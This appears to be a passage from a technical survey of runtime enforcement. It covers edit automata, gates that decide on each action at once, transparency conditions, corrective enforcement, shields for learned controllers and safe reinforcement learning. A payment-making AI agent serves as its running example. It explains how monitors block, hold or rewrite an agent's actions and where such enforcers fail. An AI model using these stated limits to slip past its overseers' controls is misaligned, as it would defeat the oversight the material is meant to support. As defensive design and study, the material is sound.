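An enforcer without the user's password can block `auth` but not insert it, so `auth` is suppressible. An enforcer can hold an action and release it later only if the action is controllable, meaning that the enforcer can both block and insert it. Khoury and Hallé's version of the renewal condition therefore requires every action that leaves the trace non-compliant to be controllable. For the confirmation policy, this includes the payment and everything the agent does between the payment and the `confirm`. If the agent sends an email in that interval and the enforcer cannot send it later, the method fails, even though the policy doesn't mention email.

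The earlier results are special cases of this scheme. If every action is suppressible, the enforceable policies are the safety properties. If every action is controllable, they are the renewal properties and the corner case. If the enforcer can only observe, it can enforce only the policy that allows everything. Giving the enforcer more control over an action, such as a way to send held emails, never makes a policy harder to enforce.

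Khoury and Hallé also examine an enforcer that must let every action through at once but may insert others afterwards. They relax transparency to accept any output that contains everything the agent did. Such an enforcer can satisfy the confirmation policy by inserting a `confirm` after each `pay`, without holding or remembering anything. In general, it can enforce a policy if that policy contains a stricter one that is both a liveness and a renewal property. For example, it can prevent an action from occurring twice in a row by inserting a different action after each occurrence. Whether the inserted action is useful depends on what it means. A `confirm` that sends a receipt does no harm, but if `confirm` records that the user agreed to the payment, inserting it would falsify the record.

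### Programs that wait for results

Ligatti and Reddy introduced the mandatory results automaton in 2010 for programs that need the result of each action before they continue. Khoury and Hallé explain that the model distinguishes the program's actions from those of the system it interacts with, and that the monitor stands between the two. The monitor has to return a result for each request.

When the agent proposes `pay(Ana, 60)`, such a monitor can either make the payment and return the bank's receipt or refuse it and return an error. To hold the payment back without returning an error, it would have to invent a receipt, and the agent might then email the invented reference number to Ana.

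Some editing remains possible. If the agent requests `read` too early, the monitor can execute `auth`, then `read`, and return the account data. The agent has made one request and received one result, although the system has performed two actions. Similarly, the monitor could execute `pay` and `confirm` together before returning the receipt. If the agent later proposes its own `confirm`, the monitor can return the stored result without executing it again. This satisfies the confirmation policy without delaying the payment, if the operator accepts a confirmation made before the agent proposes it.

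### Irreversible effects

Gates are the strictest setting because they must decide on each action without delaying it. Ray analyses them in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July 2026 whose proofs other researchers have had little time to check.

In this theory, a gate's memory consists of a finite number of control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as the logged-in user's name, and counters, including a separate one for each key, such as a recipient. The gate can also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts about the proposed action. The theorem assumes these facts are correct. If a fallible judge supplies them, the guarantees are statistical at best.

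Ray calls a prefix good if it contains no irreparable violation. He proves that a gate can soundly and transparently enforce a non-empty policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise the good prefixes. One half of the proof constructs such a gate, which tracks the executed trace, allows each action that keeps the prefix good and blocks the rest.

For the other half, suppose the policy isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite trace x whose every finite prefix can be extended to an allowed trace. If the agent proposes the actions of x one by one, it could still be following an allowed trace at each step, so transparency requires the gate to allow each action. The gate therefore executes all of x. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices fails for the same reason.

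This largely repeats the argument against precise enforcement, extended to infinite traces, and Ray doesn't claim the classical results as his own. He adds the exact correspondence with a type of memory that can handle names, amounts and an unlimited number of recipients.

Ray then uses the confirmation policy to show that gates can enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata. When the agent proposes its first `pay`, the gate must allow it, because `pay` followed by `confirm` is compliant. If the agent then stops, the payment stays unconfirmed and the gate cannot undo it. An edit automaton would hold the payment, though Ray acknowledges that this works only where a payment can be delayed. The example also relies on one `confirm` settling all earlier payments. If each payment needed its own confirmation, the edit automaton would also fail on the overlapping payments described earlier,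 if equivalence means equality.

Letting the gate substitute one action for another doesn't make more policies enforceable. Transparency forbids any change to a compliant trace, so the gate can substitute only for an action it would otherwise block. In the confirmation example, replacing `pay` with a different action would alter a compliant trace, and replacing it with an equivalent payment wouldn't solve the gate's original problem. A substitute that keeps the trace compliant can still be more useful to the agent than a block.

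The impossibility depends on the strict form of transparency as much as on irreversibility. Payments are also irreversible for the monitor that executes `pay` and `confirm` together, but it complies with the policy because the operator has agreed to treat an early confirmation as equivalent.

If the operator won't accept that, the policy or the payment tool has to change. Requiring `confirm` before `pay` turns the policy into a safety property that a gate can enforce. The limit of ten further actions after an unconfirmed payment is a poor substitute, because the gate can satisfy it by blocking the eleventh action, when the money has already gone. Some payment systems let a merchant reserve an amount and collect it later. With such a tool, the enforcer can let the agent reserve the money but block the collection until there is a confirmation.

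### Checking whether a policy forbids anything

A policy that is easy to enforce may still be hard to analyse. An operator with a long specification might want to check that it forbids something, since a misplaced condition can produce a rule that never applies. Ray shows that no algorithm can do this for every specification if the specification language includes two counters that can go up and down and that the gate can test for zero.

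Ray's proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple programs with two counters. One type of instruction adds one to a counter, and another subtracts one or, if the counter is at zero, jumps to a different instruction. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it halts. Ray converts a Minsky machine into a policy on a stream of `tick` actions. At each `tick`, the gate runs one instruction in its memory, and reaching the halt instruction counts as a violation. The policy therefore forbids something exactly when the program halts. Enforcing it is still simple, because the gate only has to run one instruction per `tick` and refuse the `tick` that would reach the halt instruction.

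Ray also identifies a class of policies for which the check is possible, again in PSPACE. In these policies, counters can only go up. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the proposed action, with a constant, and a rule about one recipient cannot refer to another recipient's counter. Two simplifications make the search finite. With a cap of 100, all totals above 100 are equally forbidden, so the analysis needs only the 102 values from 0 to 101. Because recipients don't affect one another, the analysis can follow a single recipient. If payments to anyone can break the cap, payments to that one recipient can. Ray supplies a script that compares the simplified and full versions for caps up to three and traces of up to five actions, but he describes it as a regression check, not a mechanised proof.

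The assistant's login and cap policies both belong to this class. The gate can start a new counter for each recipient each day, so the cap policy doesn't have to reset one at midnight. A cap on spending net of refunds falls outside the class, because a refund lowers the total. So does a rule that Ben may never receive more than Ana, because comparisons between counters can simulate counting down. A gate can still enforce both rules, but Ray's result doesn't guarantee that a checker can determine whether a specification containing them ever forbids anything.

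## What a rewrite must leave unchanged

Ray's gates and the hold-and-release automaton satisfy different versions of the transparency requirement. A gate must execute a compliant payment at once, while the automaton may hold it until the end of the run. Neither version restricts what an enforcer does with a proposal that breaks the policy, which is when rewriting matters most.

### Three versions of transparency

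Let P be the set of allowed traces and σ a finite proposed trace. E(σ) is everything the enforcer has output after processing exactly σ, and σᵢ is the first i actions of σ. If σ is in P, transparency can require any of the following:

- Identical output: E(σ) = σ.
- Output equal up to an equivalence relation ≈: E(σ) ≈ σ.
- Identity at every prefix: E(σᵢ) = σᵢ for every i up to the length of σ.

When a trace already satisfies the policy, precise enforcement requires the output to match it at every prefix, while effective enforcement requires only an equivalent output. An enforcer that meets the precise standard also meets the effective one under any equivalence relation, because its output is identical to the input and every trace is equivalent to itself.

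In their apple market example, Ligatti and colleagues treat paying for one apple and then taking it as equivalent to taking it and then paying.

| Enforcer | Output after `pay(1)` | Total output after `take(1)` | Strictest version satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes each action at once | `pay(1)` | `pay(1)`, `take(1)` | Identity at every prefix |
| General hold-and-release construction | nothing | `pay(1)`, `take(1)` | Identical output |
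| Automaton drawn for the market | nothing | `take(1)`, `pay(1)` | Equivalence |

The enforcer in the first row is transparent in every sense but not sound, because a customer who pays and then leaves has broken the policy.

*Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (Bielova and Massacci, 2008) defines late precise enforcement, which is stricter than requiring identical final output but looser than requiring identity at every prefix. The final output must equal σ, and the output at each step must be a prefix of σ no longer than the input so far. The hold-and-release construction satisfies this. An enforcer that responds to `pay(1)` by outputting both `pay(1)` and `take(1)`, then drops the customer's own `take(1)`, does not, because it outputs `take(1)` before the customer proposes it, even though its final output is identical to the proposal.

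Equivalence can also apply to whole systems. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes a transparent enforcer as one that leaves a well-behaved system unmodified, or at least keeps its behaviour equivalent. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) uses strong bisimilarity as the equivalence. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match any step the other takes, and the states they reach are again bisimilar. This is stricter than producing the same traces. Suppose one server accepts a request and then chooses whether to answer or refuse, while another makes that choice as it accepts. Both produce the same traces, but they aren't bisimilar, because the second server has only one option left after accepting.

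A condition that applies only to systems that never break the policy is weak protection for a language-model agent. If the agent could break the policy in even one run, the condition doesn't cover any of its compliant runs. The trace versions of the condition protect every compliant run, even if the agent could break the policy in others.

### The missing rule for forbidden traces

*A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) shows how much freedom an enforcer has when an execution σ violates a policy P. In its example, the policy requires a program to close every file it opens, and the program opens several files and closes all but the last. An enforcer could append the missing `close`, or delete the last `open` and everything the program did with that file. It could also delete the program's actions on all the files it handled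 correctly, or add events unrelated to the program. Any of these changes meets the definition of enforcement as long as the result complies with the policy.

Bielova and Massacci found the problem by accident when, as an exercise, they tried and failed to prove that the market automaton enforces the market policy, using the theorem from the same paper. Ligatti and colleagues had stated the policy only in English, so Bielova and Massacci first wrote out 15 sequences of actions and the output they expected for each. The English description was ambiguous for some of them. For example, if a customer pays for one apple, browses, then pays for two and takes two, it is unclear whether the enforcer should keep the first payment pending or drop it.

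They then followed the proof to build an automaton for the policy, and compared its output with that of the automaton in the example.

| Proposed trace | Expected output | Automaton drawn in the example | Automaton built from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pay(1)`, `take(1)` | `pay(1)`, `take(1)` | `take(1)`, `pay(1)` | `pay(1)`, `take(1)` |
| `take(1)`, `browse`, `pay(2)`, `take(2)` | `warn`, `browse`, `pay(2)`, `take(2)` | `warn`, `take(2)`, `pay(2)` | nothing |
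| `take(1)`, `pay(2)`, `take(2)` | `pay(2)`, `take(2)` | `warn` | nothing |
| `take(1)`, `browse`, `pay(1)`, `take(2)`, `browse`, `pay(2)` | `warn`, `browse`, `warn`, `browse` | `warn`, `browse` | nothing |

Ignoring the order of the two actions, both automata give the expected result on the compliant trace in the first row, but neither does on the three forbidden traces. The automaton from the proof outputs the longest allowed prefix, which is empty for each forbidden trace because the trace begins with an apple that the customer doesn't pay for straight away. The output is empty even when a valid purchase of two apples comes later. This automaton also cannot issue a warning, since it outputs only actions that the customer has proposed. The drawn automaton keeps more, but in the third row it loses a purchase that would have been valid without the first action.

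The proof builds a kind of machine that Bielova and Massacci call a Ligatti automaton. The drawn automaton belongs to a wider class, so the construction in the proof does not show that the drawn automaton is correct. Anyone who writes an enforcer by hand needs a separate argument that it enforces the intended policy. As Bielova and Massacci acknowledged in the first version of their report, late precise enforcement does not guarantee this either, because its definition does not specify how the enforcer transforms illegal input.

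None of this undermines the results on which policies edit automata can enforce. One sound and transparent machine, however wasteful, is enough to prove that a policy is enforceable. The difficulty is in choosing between machines. In a hospital example from *Towards Practical Enforcement Theories* (Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti, 2009), one forgotten protocol number would stop all requests by all doctors. Bielova and Massacci (2012) state more generally, in *Iterative enforcement by suppression*, that soundness and transparency cannot distinguish an enforcer that makes a small change from one that drops the whole execution.

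### Limiting the changes

The 2012 paper's remedy is to describe good executions as repeated iterations, so that the enforcer can remove the bad iterations and keep the good ones. If an assistant serving customers one after another skipped the login for one of them, the enforcer would drop only that customer's actions. This works well when the iterations are independent. It doesn't suit the cap policy, which allows a single payment of 60 but not two on the same day. Treating the whole day as one iteration would be worse, because the enforcer would then remove both payments.

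A remedy called predictability is based on the idea of continuity in calculus. A small enough change in the input of a continuous function produces only a small change in its output. Similarly, if a proposal is close to some allowed trace, a predictable enforcer's output should also be close to that trace. This requires a measure of distance between traces. A common choice is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

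Suppose an allowed trace τ consists of `auth`, `read` and 98 further actions, and the agent proposes τ without `auth`. The proposal is at distance 1 from τ. The general hold-and-release construction outputs nothing, which is at distance 100 from τ. An enforcer that inserts the missing `auth` outputs τ, at distance 0.

With edit distance, though, the textbook definition of continuity adds nothing to transparency. It requires that for every ε > 0 there be some δ > 0 such that, whenever the proposal is within δ of τ, the output is within ε of τ. Choosing δ = ½ always satisfies this, because edit distances are whole numbers and the only proposal within ½ of τ is τ itself, which transparency already covers. A useful rule has to state a bound, for example that one mistake by the agent may move the output at most two edits from τ.

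Khoury and Tawbi took another route, which they call corrective enforcement. In *Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies* (2011) and *Equivalence-preserving corrective enforcement of security properties* (2015), they start from the observation that a monitor's licence to transform executions makes many more policies enforceable, and that this licence needs limits. *A Modular Runtime Enforcement Model using Multi-Traces*, by Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, describes the limit as an equivalence relation or a preorder that also covers invalid traces. (A preorder ranks traces as at least as good as one another and permits ties.)

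Corrective enforcement needs an equivalence relation that ignores whatever is wrong with a trace and preserves something else that matters. It can't use the relation from effective enforcement, because under that relation no forbidden trace has a compliant equivalent.

In the file example, the enforcer might have to preserve the set of files that the program both opened and closed. If it must preserve this set exactly, it can delete the unfinished last file, but it cannot append the missing `close`, because that would add a file to the set. A preorder that only forbids losing completed files allows both repairs. Taleb and colleagues suggest using the number of completed open-close pairs, which also prevents the enforcer from deleting them. But a count alone would let the enforcer replace one completed file with another.

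Even with such limits, several repairs may remain. Taleb and colleagues therefore divide enforcement into stages. The first generates the modified traces that the enforcer is able to produce, the second discards those that violate the policy, and the third ranks the rest by an order that the user supplies. In one of their examples, a program may not send data after reading a secret file unless it first records the sending in a log. If it tries to send without a log entry, the enforcer could stop the run, insert the entry, or drop either the read or the send. (An enforcer that must decide on each action at once has fewer options, because the read has already happened by the time the program tries to send.)

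The order of preference among repairs can depend on circumstances that the policy doesn't mention. If an enforcer takes a resource from a user who won't release it, one operator may want to share it equally and another to minimise its idle time. Taleb and colleagues cite a related method by Drábik and colleagues, which assigns a cost to each of the enforcer's actions and looks for the lowest-cost repair. Taleb and colleagues consider a fixed cost per action too rigid, since the value of a repair often depends on context.

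The simplest ranking puts the repair with the fewest changes first. The paper by Aceto and colleagues gives an example of an enforcer that makes few changes, for a server that must not accept a second request before answering the first. The enforcer can only drop actions. It passes the first request, drops any others until the server answers, and then starts again. Given `request`, `request`, `answer`, `request`, `answer`, it drops only the second request. A cruder enforcer might drop every request from the first violation onward. It would still be sound and leave every compliant trace alone, but it would drop two requests from this trace. Shields for learned controllers also limit how far they deviate from the controller's choices, and an enforcer that sees a whole plan can minimise changes across all its steps.

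### Two payments of 60

The cap policy shows what such measures can and cannot settle. Suppose the assistant proposes `pay(Ana, 60)` twice on the same day, the daily cap is 100, and Ana receives no other payments that day or the next. The enforcer could drop the second payment, cut it to 40, or hold it until the next day, and all three repairs are sound.

To calculate edit distance, we can write the end of the day as an event, `midnight`, which the enforcer observes but cannot move. The proposed trace is then `pay(Ana, 60)`, `pay(Ana, 60)`, `midnight`. The table's other measure is the difference between the total the assistant proposed to pay, 120, and the total Ana eventually receives.

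| Repair | Executed trace | Edit distance | Difference in total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | `pay(Ana, 60)`, `midnight` | 1 | 60 |
| Cut | `pay(Ana, 60)`, `pay(Ana, 40)`, `midnight` | 1 | 20 |
| Delay | `pay(Ana, 60)`, `midnight`, `pay(Ana, 60)` | 2 | 0 |

Edit distance ranks the delay last, because moving an action takes a deletion and an insertion. Dropping and cutting tie, because a change from 60 to 40 counts the same as any other substitution. The difference in the total ranks the delay first and dropping last. Small changes to either measure alter these rankings. If swapping two neighbouring events counts as one edit, all three repairs tie at 1. If we compare the amounts day by day, the delay becomes the worst repair at 120, because Ana receives 60 too little on the first day and 60 too much on the second.

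Predictability also depends on how the distance between proposals is measured. Suppose the second payment is 41 instead of 60. The nearest allowed proposal has a second payment of 40. Cutting the payment produces exactly that proposal, whereas dropping it gives Ana 40 less, even though the original total was only 1 over the cap. Dropping therefore makes the kind of jump that predictability is meant to exclude if distance is measured in money, but not if it is measured in edits, because dropping the payment is only one edit away from paying 40.

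A better measure would not solve the underlying problem, which is that the user could have had different reasons for the same two payments:

- If the agent repeated a payment after a timeout, the user wanted only one. Dropping the second is right, and a delay merely postpones the mistake.
- If the user owed Ana 120 and wanted her to have as much as possible today, cutting is the best of the three, provided that somebody pays the remaining 20 later.
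- If the payments settle two invoices that Ana accepts only in full, and the second is due next week, the delay is right. A payment of 40 would settle nothing.

The proposed trace is identical in all three cases, so a rule whose only inputs are this trace and the possible repairs must return the same repair each time. That repair will be wrong in at least two of the cases. This applies to any rule based on a distance, cost function or preorder over these traces.

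### Can an equivalence relation represent the user's intent?

The best argument for an equivalence relation is that it makes part of the user's intent checkable. Before the run, an operator can specify that closing a file twice is equivalent to closing it once, or that payments to unrelated people may go out in either order. Every run then follows the same rule, and someone can prove that the enforcer respects it. The operator can also list only substitutions that are certainly harmless and have the enforcer refuse or ask about everything else, though the relation will then miss some acceptable rewrites.

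A supporter can also reply that the trace with two payments was ambiguous because its actions recorded too little. If each payment included an invoice number, a relation could treat repeated payments of one invoice as equivalent to a single payment, and keep payments of different invoices distinct.

The best argument against requiring a rewrite to be equivalent to the original plan is that equivalence must be symmetric and transitive. Acceptable substitutions often aren't symmetric. A user may be happy for a payment to arrive a day early but object if it arrives a day late. A preorder avoids this problem because it doesn't have to be symmetric. Transitivity is the more difficult requirement. If a delay of one minute never matters, then 1,440 such delays don't matter either, and paying tomorrow is equivalent to paying today. The operator can prevent this by grouping times into calendar days,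 but then 23:59 and 00:01 fall into different groups, although hardly any user would care about the two minutes. A preorder doesn't help here, because it is also transitive. The operator could instead accept any rewrite within a fixed distance of the plan it changes, but then a chain of small rewrites, for instance by several enforcers in a row, can add up to a large one.

Richer actions also take more work to specify. An invoice number distinguishes a duplicate from a second bill, but it doesn't show whether Ana accepts instalments or wants the invoice paid in full. Recording that takes another field, and recording a due date takes one more. Each field adds a little more of the user's intent to the specification, but somebody has to anticipate the need for it and fill it in correctly.

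The objections are weaker for compliant traces, where the relation only has to identify changes that nobody would mind and the enforcer can always make no changes. The enforcer can't leave a forbidden trace unchanged, and the available repairs may all differ in ways that matter to the user. In the example, the enforcer could execute the first payment, refuse the second and report that 40 remains under today's cap. The agent, which may have read the invoices, or the user, who knows what the money was for, would then choose between dropping, cutting and delaying.

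## Shields and safety filters for learned controllers

In the example of the two payments, the enforcer could refuse the second one and leave the choice of repair to someone else. An enforcer for a traffic light cannot simply refuse an output, because the light must show some colour at every moment. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) designed enforcers for reactive systems of this kind, which receive an input at each time step and must produce an output in the same step. The enforcer can only replace the current output with another. It cannot stop the run, hold an output back, or add or remove time steps.

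Shields have been built for hardware designs, or controllers, that are too complex for anyone to prove correct or that come from suppliers who don't share the source code. A shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and corrects an output when it breaks a policy. The shield covers only a few critical rules and doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. A program can therefore generate the shield even when nobody can verify the controller, and the same shield works for any controller with the same inputs and outputs.

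### From a specification to a game

The example in *Shield Synthesis* is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. An output such as `gr` means that the highway has green and the farm road red. There are three rules:

1. The two lights are never both green.
2. If an emergency vehicle is approaching, both lights are red.
3. The output never changes directly from `gr` to `rg` or back, but passes through `rr`.

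The first two rules need no memory. Let p be 1 if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and let h and f be 1 if the controller proposes green for the highway and the farm road. The corrected outputs are then

h′ = ¬p ∧ h and f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f.

If the controller proposes two greens, these formulas keep the highway green and turn the farm road red. A shield that always output `rr` (both red) would also comply, but the controller would then have no effect on the lights.

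The third rule depends on the previous output, so the shield needs an automaton. Its states are H (highway green), B (both red) and F (farm road green), and any output missing from the table leads to an error state.

| State | Allowed outputs without an emergency vehicle | Allowed output with one |
|---|---|---|
| H | `gr` (stay in H), `rr` (go to B) | `rr` (go to B) |
| B | `gr` (go to H), `rr` (stay in B), `rg` (go to F) | `rr` (stay in B) |
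| F | `rg` (stay in F), `rr` (go to B) | `rr` (go to B) |

The next step treats this automaton as a game between the environment and the system. In each round the environment picks an input, the system picks an output, and the automaton moves to its next state. The system wins if the game never reaches the error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

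An algorithm finds this region by elimination. It begins with the set W₀ of all safe states and repeatedly discards those from which some input leaves no good output:

Wₙ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wₙ : for every input x there is an output y with δ(g, x, y) ∈ Wₙ}.

Here δ(g, x, y) is the state that follows g. The algorithm stops when a round discards no states. It then records, for each remaining state and input, an output that keeps the game inside the region. These outputs form a strategy that a small circuit or program can carry out. In the final game for the shield, the environment chooses the controller's proposals as well as the outside inputs, so a winning strategy works whatever the controller proposes.

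### Correcting an output before anything is wrong

The three rules above never require early action. Showing `rr` is always allowed, so the elimination discards nothing. This changes if an output restricts what the system can do later.

Suppose a traffic light has two rules. It must be red while an emergency vehicle is at the crossing, and once it turns green it must stay green for at least two steps. A sensor reads `clear`, `near` or `here`. The reading after `clear` is `clear` or `near`, the reading after `near` is always `here`, and the reading after `here` is `here` or `clear`.

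| Latest reading | Light | What the next step allows | In the winning region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clear` | Red | It can stay red | Yes |
| `clear` | Green for one step | It must stay green, and the vehicle cannot arrive yet | Yes |
| `clear` | Green for longer | It can turn red | Yes |
| `near` | Red | It can stay red | Yes |
| `near` | Green for one step | The vehicle arrives, so one rule demands red and the other green | No |
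| `near` | Green for longer | It can turn red as the vehicle arrives | Yes |
| `here` | Red | It can stay red | Yes |

Suppose the light is red, the sensor reads `near`, and the controller proposes green. Neither rule forbids green in this step, but if the light turns green now, every output in the next step breaks a rule, so the shield has to keep the light red. In the terms of Basin and colleagues, the vehicle's arrival is an observable action, which the enforcer can see but not prevent, so the shield has to act before the vehicle arrives.

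If the sensor gives no warning, `here` can follow `clear`, so every new green light is a losing move and the shield keeps the light red forever. It does so even on days when no emergency vehicle comes and the controller's proposals would have broken no rule. Strict transparency would forbid the corrections on those days, because the proposed trace complies. A shield must guarantee compliance for every possible input, so it also overrides proposals that would have complied only by luck. Bloem and colleagues give a more abstract example with the same structure, in which an output moves the system to a state where the next input alone determines whether a violation occurs.

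### Limiting how far the shield deviates

After the shield corrects an error, it isn't obvious which state to continue from. Suppose the crossing is in state F and the controller proposes `gg`. The correct output could have been `rg`, which leads to F, or `rr`, which leads to B. If the shield picks the wrong state, it may treat the controller's next correct output as another error.

Bloem and colleagues therefore make the shield track both states until later outputs rule one out, a principle they call "innocent until proved guilty". If the controller next outputs `gr`, which is legal only from B, the shield treats `rr` as the intended earlier output. The shield records a second violation only if the new output is illegal from every tracked state.

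They tested the crossing's shield on a controller with two deliberate bugs. In rare circumstances the controller switched directly from `rg` to `gr`, and when an emergency vehicle approached, it turned only the highway's light red.

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | `rg` | `rg` |
| 7 | No | `gr` | `rr` |
| 8 | No | `gr` | `gr` |
| 11 | No | `rr` | `rr` |
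| 12 | Yes | `rg` | `rr` |
| 13 | No | `rr` | `rr` |

At step 7 the shield could also have complied by staying at `rg`, but it would then have had to correct the controller's `gr` at step 8 too, so `rr` was the better choice.

To build this preference into the game, Bloem and colleagues introduced the k-stabilising shield. Once a violation becomes unavoidable in the worst case, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps, including the current one. The game has a counter for this recovery period, and the shield loses if it deviates outside it. The synthesis program tries k = 1 first and raises k until it finds a winning strategy. The shield for the crossing is 1-stabilising.

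For some specifications, no finite k is enough. Suppose a controller must output either A forever or B forever, and its first output is neither. The shield must replace that output with A or B. If it picks A and the controller outputs B from then on, the shield must overrule the controller at every later step, although the controller made only one mistake. Bloem and colleagues also describe a more computationally demanding game that determines whether any finite k is enough.

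The k-stabilising shield has a more practical weakness, which is that it assumes errors are rare. If the controller commits a second violation during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode. It still enforces the policy, but it no longer tries to stay close to the controller, and it never leaves this mode. So two errors in quick succession can cost the controller its influence for the rest of the run. Wu, Zeng and Wang (2016), in *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error*, designed a shield for such bursts. It has no fail-safe mode and keeps minimising the deviation however closely the errors follow one another. (Bloem and colleagues had mentioned a simpler change, restarting the counter at each new violation, though this makes it harder for a shield to exist.)

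*DCSYNTH* (2017) presents a tool for synthesising controllers and shields. According to the paper, the burst-error shield matches the controller whenever the controller's output meets the specification. The tool adds soft requirements, such as keeping the shield's output equal to the controller's, which the shield satisfies as often as it can without breaking the policy. The synthesis program uses these requirements to choose among permissible corrections.

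A related kind of shield minimises the expected number of deviations over the next H steps. At step 7 of the crossing example, suppose that in the next step the controller will propose `gr` with probability 0.9 and `rg` with probability 0.1, and that no emergency vehicle is coming. The calculation for H = 2 is:

- If the shield outputs `rr` now, both proposals are legal next, so the expected number of deviations is 1.
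- If the shield outputs `rg` now, it must correct a `gr` in the next step, so the expected number is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

With H = 1, the two options would tie. A longer horizon gives better corrections but takes more computation, and the quality of the result depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. Minimising an average also doesn't limit the deviations in any single run, whereas a k-stabilising shield does.

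Shields take so long to compute that all of this is limited to small specifications. Bloem and colleagues tested their prototype on nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. The prototype took 0.1 seconds on an automaton with 3 states and 242 seconds on one with 18, and on three of the nine sets it had not finished after an hour. They prove a bound on the running time that is exponential in the number of states. They argue that critical rules are usually few and simple, which is plausible for a traffic light but less so for a long company policy.

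The arbiter also shows that a correction can leave the controller's internal state out of step with what was executed. In one test, a miscounting arbiter tried to start a new burst of data transfers before the previous one had ended, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter's internal state still recorded a burst in progress, so it waited for four transfers that belonged to no burst. Its state matched the shield's again only after those transfers, although the executed trace complied throughout.

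### Masking, replacement and projection

The shields described so far choose among combinations of on/off signals and don't handle real-valued signals, such as a steering angle or a motor's thrust. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (2019) extends the method to these signals. Control engineers had also developed their own enforcers for continuous actions, often called safety filters.

Both kinds of enforcer are useful in reinforcement learning, where a controller, called the agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent typically explores at random, so it can do damage while it is still learning. Subtracting reward for dangerous actions doesn't fully prevent this, because the agent has to take some of them to learn from the penalty, and even then it isn't guaranteed to avoid them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys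 47 papers on methods intended to give hard safety guarantees both during and after training.

All these methods need a safety function φ. For a state s and an action a, φ(s, a) = 1 if a verification procedure has shown the action to be safe, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject an action that is in fact safe, but it must never accept one that isn't. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they use φ:

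- Masking removes the unsafe actions beforehand, so the agent can only choose a safe one.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely and swaps an unsafe choice for some safe action. The substitute may be a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller, such as an emergency brake.
- Projection also waits for the agent's choice, but swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one.

Suppose a vehicle's agent picks `left` with probability 0.5, `straight` with 0.3 and `right` with 0.2, and `left` is unsafe.

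| Method | `left` | `straight` | `right` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection, with `straight` nearest to `left` | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Masking divides each safe action's probability by 0.5, the total probability of the safe actions, so it preserves the agent's preference between `straight` and `right`. Random replacement splits the probability of `left` equally between `straight` and `right`, which makes the agent explore more. Projection moves all of the probability of `left` to the nearest safe action. With continuous actions, projection makes the agent try actions on the edge of the safe set far more often than those in the interior.

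Projection solves a constrained minimisation problem. If a is the proposed action, the enforcer executes

ã = arg min dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1,

where the minimum is over all possible actions â. For a worked case, take a robot at the point (0, 0) on a flat floor. Its action is how far it moves east and north in one step, and a diagonal wall makes every position with east + north > 4 unsafe. The robot can always stop dead, so an action is safe if it ends on the near side of the wall or touching it. The agent proposes (4, 2), which adds up to 6. With ordinary straight-line distance, the enforcer has to minimise

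(â₁ − 4)² + (â₂ − 2)² subject to â₁ + â₂ ≤ 4.

The proposal is beyond the wall, so the nearest safe point lies on the wall, where â₂ = 4 − â₁. Substituting this into the squared distance gives (â₁ − 4)² + (2 − â₁)². The derivative, 4â₁ − 12, is zero at â₁ = 3, so the robot moves to (3, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the proposal. A fail-safe controller that stopped the robot would execute (0, 0), which is about 4.47 from the proposal.

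The same comparison applies to the assistant's cap policy. When the enforcer cuts the second payment from 60 to 40, it projects the payment onto the cap, with distance measured in money. When the enforcer drops the payment, it substitutes the fail-safe action of doing nothing. There is no comparable distance between `pay` and `read`, and Krasowski and colleagues note that this lack of a distance may make projection impossible for discrete actions.

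Real systems have momentum, so the constraint must also rule out actions that are safe now but leave no way to stop in time. Projection methods mostly do this in one of two ways. A control barrier function scores how safe each state is, and the constraint limits how fast an action may lower the score as it approaches zero. Model predictive control searches for a short sequence of actions whose first action is close to the proposed one and which ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. If a search fails, the enforcer continues with the last plan it found.

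Changing an action also affects what the agent learns. If the agent proposed (4, 2) and the enforcer executed (3, 1), the learning algorithm can credit the reward to either action. Crediting the executed action accurately records what happened, but some algorithms assume that every action in their data came from the agent's current policy, which in reinforcement learning means its rule for choosing actions. A third option is to credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the enforcer intervenes.

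### The benchmark of 2022

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated balancing tasks. In one, the agent keeps an inverted pendulum upright. In the other, it holds a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, at a fixed point while random disturbances push it around in a vertical plane. They trained five versions of common learning algorithms, each from ten random starting points, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. They also trained agents without any enforcer.

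None of the protected agents left the safe set, as the theory predicts. The agents without an enforcer kept committing violations during training even after their performance levelled off. The table gives the average reward on the quadrotor task for three of the learning algorithms after training, without penalties for interventions. Values closer to zero are better.

| Learning algorithm | No enforcer | Projection | Random replacement | Masking |
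|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.31 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

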